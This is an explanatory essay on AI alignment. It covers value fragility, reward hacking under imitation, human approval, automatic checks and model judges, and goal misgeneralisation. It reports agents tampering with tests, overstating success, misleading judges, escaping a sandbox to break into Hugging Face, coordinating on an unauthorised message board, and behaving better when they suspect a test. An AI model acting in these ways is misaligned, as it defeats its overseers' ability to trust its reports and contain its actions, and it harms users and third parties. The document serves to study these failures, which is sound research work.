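In 2009, Yudkowsky called human value fragile, meaning that a world optimised for a slightly altered version of it would have little value. Two papers from 2026 give conditions under which this is true.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who deploy an agent once its values pass a test of similarity to human values. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit, whatever the method, reduces expected human value to the worst possible level. They ask how strict the test must be to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

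If there are finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, the test must allow no errors. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one train turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. A proxy that gives the same values to the first three outcomes but a 1 to the crash is catastrophic, although it has only one error. If people consider some outcomes perfect, the test can usually allow some errors, because a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect outcome as well as a bad one.

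When outcomes vary continuously, no degree of similarity between a proxy and human values makes the proxy safe to optimise without limit. Cross and colleagues take a proxy that matches human values almost everywhere and add a very narrow spike in its score at the worst outcome. Narrowing the spike makes the proxy's error rate on a random sample arbitrarily small, but unlimited optimisation still selects the worst outcome.

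The effect depends on how strong the optimisation is. Suppose a million outcomes are equally likely, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and a proxy scores them all correctly except the worst, which it scores as 1. One of the optimisers Cross and colleagues describe multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(k × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger k means stronger optimisation.

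| Strength k | Chance of the worst outcome | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Up to a strength of 50, the single error hardly matters, and optimisation nearly doubles the expected value. By 150, almost nothing is left.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include everything people value but give some of it the wrong weight. For example, a restaurant agent's proxy may count both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. A compromise is efficient if nothing can improve one quality without reducing another. They prove that, when the range of possible outcomes is bounded, optimising a proxy with the wrong weights can reduce human value to a given level if and only if some efficient compromise is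 that bad. If people would be content with every efficient compromise, wrong weights do limited harm.

All three results concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists, and Cross and colleagues say that these results do not show how likely training is to produce one. A narrow spike at the worst possible outcome would be unnatural for a network to learn, because networks tend to favour simple functions. Estimating the risk would require a theory of which errors training tends to produce.

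The researchers who used the example of vegetables and ice cream take a different approach. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a safe objective has to contain. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They compare an agent that acts without any information, which is useless but mostly harmless, with a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be much worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the designers must supply at least

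bits = (1/p) × D(v, s)

Here p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, v is the threshold, and s is the average result of maximising an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and s. For v = 0.5 and s = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers need at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so they would need more than two billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes.

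The bound applies when the designers fix the objective in advance and the agent knows its environment well enough to find the best policy. It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is the weakest part of the argument. People value similar outcomes similarly, and a model trained on human writing starts with a lot of information about what they value. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement would remain about as large. But their argument assumes that an agent that cannot reach one outcome in a group cannot reach the others either, and knowing the value of a whole group would be most useful when that assumption is false.

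They accept that designers can usually correct any particular failure they have identified. In their example, an agent that runs an electricity grid reduces the number of recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns. A designer could forbid this, but there may be too many other ways to fail to list in advance. Hibbard's conditions on average happiness had the same weakness.

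### How far real training goes

The most pessimistic of these results apply to an optimiser that finds the best policy or gets arbitrarily close to it. Defenders of learned objectives can reply that real training does neither. Developers limit the number of training steps, penalise divergence from the original model and stop when results get worse. In the table of a million outcomes, a developer who stopped at a strength of 50 would get nearly all the benefit and little of the risk.

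Marklund and colleagues prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' law, that supports this reply. However little information designers can supply, there is some proxy that, when optimised to a limited extent, yields a better policy than the best one chosen without information. The only condition is that, among the policies that look equally good without information, some might turn out better than others. They also note that companies usually stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen, so it is not explicitly optimising the objective while in use. Whether it might still pursue a goal of its own depends on what the network learned in training.

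The reply is strongest when developers can tell where to stop. They cannot tell from the proxy score, which keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall. They need a separate check, such as new human judgments, that remains accurate for the behaviour optimisation produces. The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found would make the peak easier to predict, but Skalse and colleagues describe earlier cases in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy reward continued to rise. They also cite a 2022 study in which researchers built flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

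Another option is to limit the search. Cross and colleagues recommend studying quantilisers, systems that choose at random from a top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. In the example of a million outcomes, choosing from the top 1% gives an expected value of about 0.90 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst outcome. This works because the proxy overrates only one outcome. If half of the top 1% were bad, the quantiliser would choose a bad outcome half the time.

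An objective that scores outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but any limit that keeps the system close to familiar behaviour makes it less likely to discover that cure.

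## Four training signals used on language models and how each fails

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example of reward hacking, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well a player raced.

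The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping does not have to change which policy is best. Suppose the designers add reward for each metre the boat gains along the course and subtract the same amount for each metre it loses. Without discounting, the total reward for a full circle is then zero, because the boat ends where it began. The targets instead added reward on every lap with no matching deduction, so circling scored higher than finishing.

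That repair requires a measure of progress, and few of the tasks people give language models have one. Developers instead train these models mainly on four other signals. A scheme that alignment researchers debated in August 2026 matches each signal with a typical kind of misbehaviour.

| Signal | What earns a good score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Predicting what a person wrote next | Any vice found in the text |
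| Approval from people | An answer that a person prefers | Flattery |
| Automatic checks | Passing a test or matching an answer key | Passing by any available means |
| Judgment by another model | An answer that the judge rates highly | Misleading the judge |

The scheme describes what models do and leaves aside whether they have hidden motives.

### Imitation of text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a huge quantity of text. The loss is the same cross-entropy used for the smile classifier, with the actual next token as the label. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as examples of good answers. To write, the model picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so its output comes from predictions about what people would write.

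The next-token prediction loss rewards accurate prediction of bad conduct as much as good conduct. Suppose one side makes threats in 5% of the quarrels in the training text. A model that gives threats a probability of 5% has an average loss of 0.20 on that choice. A model that gives them 1% has a loss of 0.24, so gradient descent raises its probability of threats toward 5%.

The famous case is the chatbot, internally named Sydney, that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It started arguments with users and responded defensively when they corrected it. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Within days Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day.

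According to the August scheme, Sydney had learned by imitation alone, without reinforcement learning, and its jealousy and spite came from the people and characters in its training text. Critics accept that imitation might explain how a model can produce this general type of behaviour. But other chatbots of the period had also learned from human text, and they behaved much less like this. Something else, perhaps the choice of fine-tuning examples or Microsoft's instructions, has to explain why Sydney in particular wrote like a jealous lover.

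Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers controlled the training text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

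The size of the effect depends on the questions. On a set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That model almost never gave misaligned answers, so flawed code was not enough to cause the change. Imitation may explain the difference. People who secretly put flaws in a stranger's program tend to be malicious in other ways, so training a model to write secretly flawed code may also make it more likely to write other malicious text.

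Imitation's failure seems the easiest of the four to correct, at least in principle, because developers can change the text the model learns from. They could filter out cruel dialogue or train only on the writing of people they admire. But a model trained this way would be less capable. Until about mid-2024, leading models were trained mostly by imitation, and companies then added much more reinforcement learning to make them more capable.

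### Approval from people

Sycophancy, or flattery, is the typical failure of RLHF. It is also a risk of direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

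In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had made several changes that each looked helpful. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The button signal can make training favour flattery even with a minority of the weight. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the button signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average, the flattering answer scores higher once the buttons have more than about 36% of the weight, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

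OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who enjoy flattery will press the thumbs-up button for it, and they will also prefer the more flattering model in a trial.

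### Automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a person to score the model's output. For a math problem, the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt receives an advantage of 0.75, which makes its steps more likely, and each failing attempt receives −0.25, which makes its steps less likely. Because the program checks only whether the tests pass, an attempt that rewrites the tests to accept anything receives the same 0.75 as one that solves the problem.

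Hard problems make this worse. Suppose seven of the model's eight attempts are honest and fail, and the other passes by altering the tests. The average reward is 0.125, so the tampering receives 0.875 and each honest attempt receives −0.125, which means that training on this problem encourages only cheating.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that by mid-2025 models from several developers had exploited bugs in its scoring code or interfered with a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores. METR did not think the models had misunderstood what users wanted. The models showed awareness that users would not want this behaviour, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

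Comparisons between related models suggest that reinforcement learning is partly responsible. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's step-by-step thinking, raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a model that had cheated 10% of the time would cheat between 13% and 27% of the time after the training. Models also cheated somewhat more often when they were allowed to reason for longer, although this varied between tasks. Common precautions at the time of use did not eliminate the behaviour.

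*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, working out an answer from nearby file information, or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. A DeepSeek model trained with heavy reinforcement learning exploited the tasks much more often than a sibling model trained without it. Making the test environments harder to exploit lowered the rates.

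The effect does not appear in every training run. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to produce reward hacking with RLVR in two of the smaller Qwen 3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, under many different settings. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. A possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that training can only reinforce a cheat the model has already tried, and a weaker model may rarely find one. If so, the problem should grow as models become more capable.

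### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious public case of cheating on an automatic check happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI agent can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had removed or reduced the model's usual safeguards to see what it could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where the answers to the test were stored.

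Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI confirmed five days later that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, many about ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

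OpenAI had asked the agents to hack the test's own targets, so a plan to deceive the scorer aimed for a higher score instead of following the instruction. This counts against the view of some commentators that the agents had simply followed their instructions too zealously. The difficulty of the test also fits the pattern of the eight attempts. In the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the most successful model solved 157 of the 898 tasks, so an honest attempt usually failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks without a safe exit as part of its explanation.

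OpenAI's investigators also found that the habits behind the attack had grown during training. The models increasingly probed their environments for weaknesses, and those that had completed tasks with the help of an earlier message board in May were more likely to join a new one later. Willison (2026), commenting on OpenAI's timeline, which begins with a new training run on 7 May, suspected that the model was still in training, although early reports had described the incident as a test of a finished model. He thought this was the key to what went wrong. Besides spoiling a result, as it would in an evaluation, a cheat that succeeds during training makes further cheating more likely.

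The case is strong evidence that a capable agent can go to great lengths to satisfy a check. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and monitored these runs less closely than its customers' use of released models. The finding about training is evidence that the reward contributed to the behaviour, but does not establish what the agents were trying to achieve when they attacked Hugging Face.

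### Judgment by another model

For many tasks, such as writing a research report or designing software, nobody can write a test that decides whether the result is sound. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model scores the answer against written criteria, and the score becomes the reward. Developers use this method both to shape a model's conduct, with criteria about honesty or harm, and to improve its work, for instance by having the scoring model look for gaps in a mathematical proof.

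A judge that reads ordinary language can score a response against the evident intention behind a request, which a test suite cannot do. If a coding agent deletes the failing tests, a competent judge will detect this and lower the score. The judge's scores are less reliable for anything it cannot check.

Suppose an agent finishes only part of a difficult job. An honest report earns 7 points out of 10. A report that claims complete success earns 10 if the judge believes it and 0 if the judge catches the false claim. The false report has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%. Training with this scoring rule therefore favours honesty on easy tasks, where the judge will usually notice a false claim, and exaggeration on hard tasks, where the judge can't keep track of the details.

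In a 2026 essay, "Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me", the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that models overstated how well they had done, mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. He based this on his own work with the models, and other heavy users have described the same thing.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which the model at first appeared to have almost stopped cheating. When peralice read the transcripts that an automatic grader had flagged for cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. But the code used slightly different numbers from those the model had described, and the difference changed what the solution did. A judge that relied on the explanation would have passed the work.

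None of this proves that using other models as judges caused the behaviour. Companies publish little about how they train their models, and a person who reads only the final report would reward the same exaggeration.

### Where the categories overlap

That last point is one of the main objections to the August scheme. Human raters at AI companies often read long transcripts and score them against written criteria, just as model judges do. A model judge can also play an ordinary user and report which answer that user would like. Flattery and false reports of success both work by gaining the grader's approval. The reply is that people and models have different weaknesses, so training will produce different ways of pleasing each.

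The reply is true but incomplete, because what the judge can see may matter more than what kind of judge it is. Lang and colleagues' results on raters who read only a log do not depend on the rater being human. A careful model with access to all the files would leave less room for deception than a hurried person with a summary. The purpose of the grading also matters. Someone who wants a friendlier chatbot and someone who wants a better theorem-prover will reward different things, whether they use people or models as judges.

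If training rewards whatever persuades a model judge, a capable enough model should eventually learn to attack the judge directly, for instance with text that makes the judge give full marks regardless of quality. One critic pointed out that no major developer seemed to have reported this, although models attempt similar attacks on automatic scorers in security tests. Perhaps models cannot yet do it reliably, or perhaps polishing their answers already earns nearly all the available reward.

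The signals are also hard to separate in a finished model. Developers sometimes train a new model to imitate an older one's output. If RLVR taught the older model to cheat, the new one can learn to cheat from that output, even though it was trained only to imitate. Developers also usually apply several signals to the same model. The August scheme allows for this and predicts that a model will behave differently depending on which kind of grading a situation resembles.

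### Behaviour when a model expects to be graded

Experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, fits that prediction. The model cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Yet a programmer who used it almost every day that summer wrote that he could hardly recall it cheating. He mostly discussed software design with it, which has no hidden answer key. He argued that if the test had measured a general tendency to cheat, the model would have been nearly useless, because it would have looked for ways around every request.

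He distinguished between two things that training might have produced. One is reflexes, habits that earned reward in training and that the model repeats where they no longer help. The other is flexible pursuit of reward, in which the model works out what a grader wants and adapts its methods to get it. Overstated reports look to him like reflexes, because he could easily get Claude Opus to agree that he disliked them, yet it kept writing them, when a system flexibly seeking his approval would have stopped.

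Other researchers objected that he gave too much weight to his own experience. They said they see reward hacking fairly often in routine coding, and they cited experiments in which OpenAI models adapted to what they had learned about a grader's preferences. He accepted those experiments and said his argument was about how behaviour depends on context. Another reader doubted that the two categories are distinct, since more varied training might gradually make reflexes more sophisticated. The Hugging Face attack involved so much planning and adaptation that "reflex" describes it poorly.

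The programmer's observation also has a simpler possible explanation. In everyday requests, a model may be unable to guess how its answer will be graded, so the safest way to earn a high grade is to do the work well. It might then cheat mostly when the scoring is obvious or honest effort has failed. One user described Claude Sonnet 5 becoming more erratic over hours of failed attempts to repair an old hard drive.

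Expecting a grade can also make a model cheat less. peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and told the model, in one line at the start of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. A model may cheat more when it expects its result to be graded and less when it expects its conduct to be graded. peralice called the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and tested one line on one task.

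Anthropic's own audits show the same difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a sibling of Fable 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model was treating a situation as a test and whether this affected its behaviour. They found such an effect in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust a good result.

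### How common cheating is now

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public set of safety tests that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

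| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
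| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Rates also differed between models from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences near the top of the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Gray Swan's data can't distinguish its rate from GPT-6.2 Sol's or rule out a rate close to Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan paid for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

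These rates are much lower than the summer's news suggests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the tests covered five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked. The two sets of results are compatible because a model that cheats in 1% of runs still counts as one that has cheated, and hard security tasks give an agent more reason to cheat than everyday tasks do.

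Other benchmarks also give different rates for the same models. On the one that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's table. Nearly all of Fable's cheating occurred in two environments, so an average over scenarios depends heavily on which scenarios the testers include. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them. However, a model can still recognise that it is being tested, and one that behaves better when it does would get a misleadingly good score.

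Whether agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what their teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Some may have taken the instruction as permission. But among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including many that rarely did so alone.

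Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Tests of one agent at a time, which produced most of the published rates, would miss this influence between agents.

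Nobody has a good estimate of how often these failures occur in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. Of 3,607 incidents, a language model classified 217 as reward hacking, 45 as tampering with tests and 328 as sycophancy. In 1,566, agents did more than the user had asked. Users reported either no lasting damage or a recoverable loss in about four cases out of five. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection does not record how many tasks went well, so it gives an idea of the problems people notice but not how often they occur. It is also likely to miss cases where a false report of success convinced the user.

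## How a loss changes a network and why the learned goal can differ from it

Rewarding a model for cheating makes it more likely to cheat again in the same situation. Its behavior in other situations depends on how the reward changed its parameters, and two models that received the same rewards in training can behave very differently afterwards.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The basic method is the policy gradient. A policy with parameters θ meets a situation s, picks an action a according to its own probabilities π, and earns a reward R. The algorithm then changes the parameters by

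change in θ = α × R × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here α is the step size. The gradient ∇ ln π(a | s) gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability changes as that parameter changes. A step along the gradient makes the action more likely in that situation, and a step against it makes the action less likely.

Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug or edit the test that exposes it. The probability that it edits the test is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a single raw score. At z = −2.20, this probability is 0.10. On one attempt, the agent edits the test. The slope of the log-probability of editing with respect to z is 1 − 0.10 = 0.9, so with a step size of 1, the result depends on the reward as follows.

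| Reward for editing the test | Change in z | New probability of editing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | +0.9 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0.04 |

The row for a reward of 1 shows the same step that gradient descent took with the smile classifier. A policy-gradient update treats the model's own action as if it were the correct label, and the reward sets how far the update moves the model and whether it moves towards or away from that label.

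If the agent fixes the bug instead, the slope is −0.1, and a reward of 1 lowers z by 0.1. The agent fixes the bug nine times as often as it edits the test, so when both actions earn 1, the changes cancel out on average. When the bug is too hard and honest attempts earn 0, while editing the test still earns 1, z rises by an average of 0.09 per attempt. The average change in z depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so engineers can subtract a group's average reward without changing the average direction of the updates.

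The reward enters this calculation as a multiplier after the agent has acted, and is not an input to the network. The network receives the request and the code. The algorithm uses the reward to adjust the parameters, then discards it. A model can still learn about its grader, for instance from a test file in its working directory or from articles about how companies train AI, but it learns this as it would any other fact. A model that learns about its grader may or may not come to care about it, and Alex Turner has based a wider argument about loss functions on that distinction.

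*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will spread. Let p be the share of outputs that show a behaviour, and let g be how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group of attempts. The behaviour's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then rise at a rate proportional to g. If the log-odds rise by 0.05 per step, a behaviour that starts in 1% of outputs takes about 92 steps to reach half of them. A behaviour that starts a hundred times rarer, in 0.01% of outputs, takes only twice as long, about 184 steps, provided that it occurs at all.

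The Beam team fitted the equation's learning constant on a single run. Across 318 runs, the equation's predictions of how much each component of the reward would improve correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. Using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, the team could also predict whether a particular misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different reward functions. This is good evidence that reward drives how often behaviours occur when developers have already measured them, but it doesn't cover behaviour in situations that training never included.

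*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for whole answers. One term in it measures how strongly training on one answer to one prompt changes the probability of a different answer to a different prompt. This term depends on the network and its earlier training, so two networks can receive the same reward for the same answer and still change differently on other prompts.

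Suppose two coding agents fix every bug in training. One is trying to do what the user wants. The other fixes bugs because it expects a grader to inspect its work, and would edit the test instead if it thought nobody would check. Both write the same code with the same probabilities, so they receive the same reward and the same loss. In each network, the update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded code. Further training of this kind would make both agents better at fixing bugs, but the reward would not favour the first agent's motive over the second's.

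### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study that followed the same procedure, trained its agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

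Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin and so earned a low score. The reward function was correct throughout, since it gave 10 for the coin and nothing for reaching the end. This failure is the reverse of the one in CoastRunners, where the boat earned a high score in a way its designers had not intended.

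This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right both earn 10 per level, so the reward does not favour either. Running right was apparently easier for the network to learn.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation strengthened the effect. At 2%, an agent that ran right and missed every displaced coin would earn on average only 0.2 less reward per level than one that always found the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent trained on these levels found coins anywhere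 in a level, including places where no coin had appeared during training.

Varying the training environment does not always correct the learned goal so quickly. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent in a maze game to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the exact corner no longer always led to the cheese.

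The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it. The training method also uses a second network output, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The policy had therefore learned to run right and the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, although the reward used to train them was correct.

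In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. This is an experimental version of Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example, but here nobody can say which choice was right, because the reward had never distinguished the line's colour from its shape.

Langosco and colleagues inferred their agents' goals from behaviour, and they note that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a network searches internally for ways to meet an objective of its own. They also used small agents and chose the coincidence between position and reward that produced the wrong goal. A developer who knows about such a coincidence can move the coin, but the problem is harder when nobody has noticed it or nobody can remove it.

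*CoinRun* also reports a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. An agent called ACE trained on the usual levels, then kept learning without reward information in levels with displaced coins. It went for the coin, and the difference therefore came from the learning method and the extra unlabelled experience.

### Correct answers, more cheating

In CoinRun, the training data left the goal ambiguous. In a 2025 experiment, language models cheated more after training, even though the training rewarded only honest solutions.

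It is natural to assume that a model that cheats in use must have earned reward for similar cheating in training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) challenges this assumption with programming problems in which one of the test cases is wrong. A model can write a correct program and fail that test, or cheat by adding a special case that returns the wrong answer the test expects. The experiment had three steps:

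1. The model solved the problems under a system prompt that encouraged it to cheat.
2. The researchers removed every solution that cheated.
3. They trained the model on the remaining solutions, with the encouragement deleted from the prompt.

After this training, the model cheated more often, even on new problems from the same source as the training problems, although every final answer it had learned from was honest.

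This probably happened because the model also learned from the reasoning before each answer. Training raises the probability of every token in an example, and a solution may contain far more reasoning than code. In the filtered data, half the reasoning traces contained a mention of a test case, 32% a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% the observation that one of the tests was incorrect. A model that gets into the habit of thinking about how to pass tests may sometimes act on it. One commenter suggested that this habit could outweigh the honest answers because the model started with weaker tendencies in how it reasoned than in how it answered.

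That explanation may be incomplete. One of the researchers sampled ten traces and found two as suspicious as the examples in the post, one borderline, and seven that looked innocent. Some of the effect may come from subtler features of text written under an instruction to cheat. A reader also worried that the filter had missed some hacks. The dataset had only 146 examples, so the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three special-cased solutions that the automatic judge had missed.

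A defender of loss functions can fairly object that the labels were perfect only for final answers. A grader that also penalised reasoning about the tests would have given a different signal and might have prevented the effect. The setup is also artificial, since developers rarely ask a model to cheat and then discard the cheating. Even so, the experiment shows that a model that cheats in use was not necessarily rewarded for cheating in training. It also identifies the prompt that produced the answer as a variable the reward leaves out.

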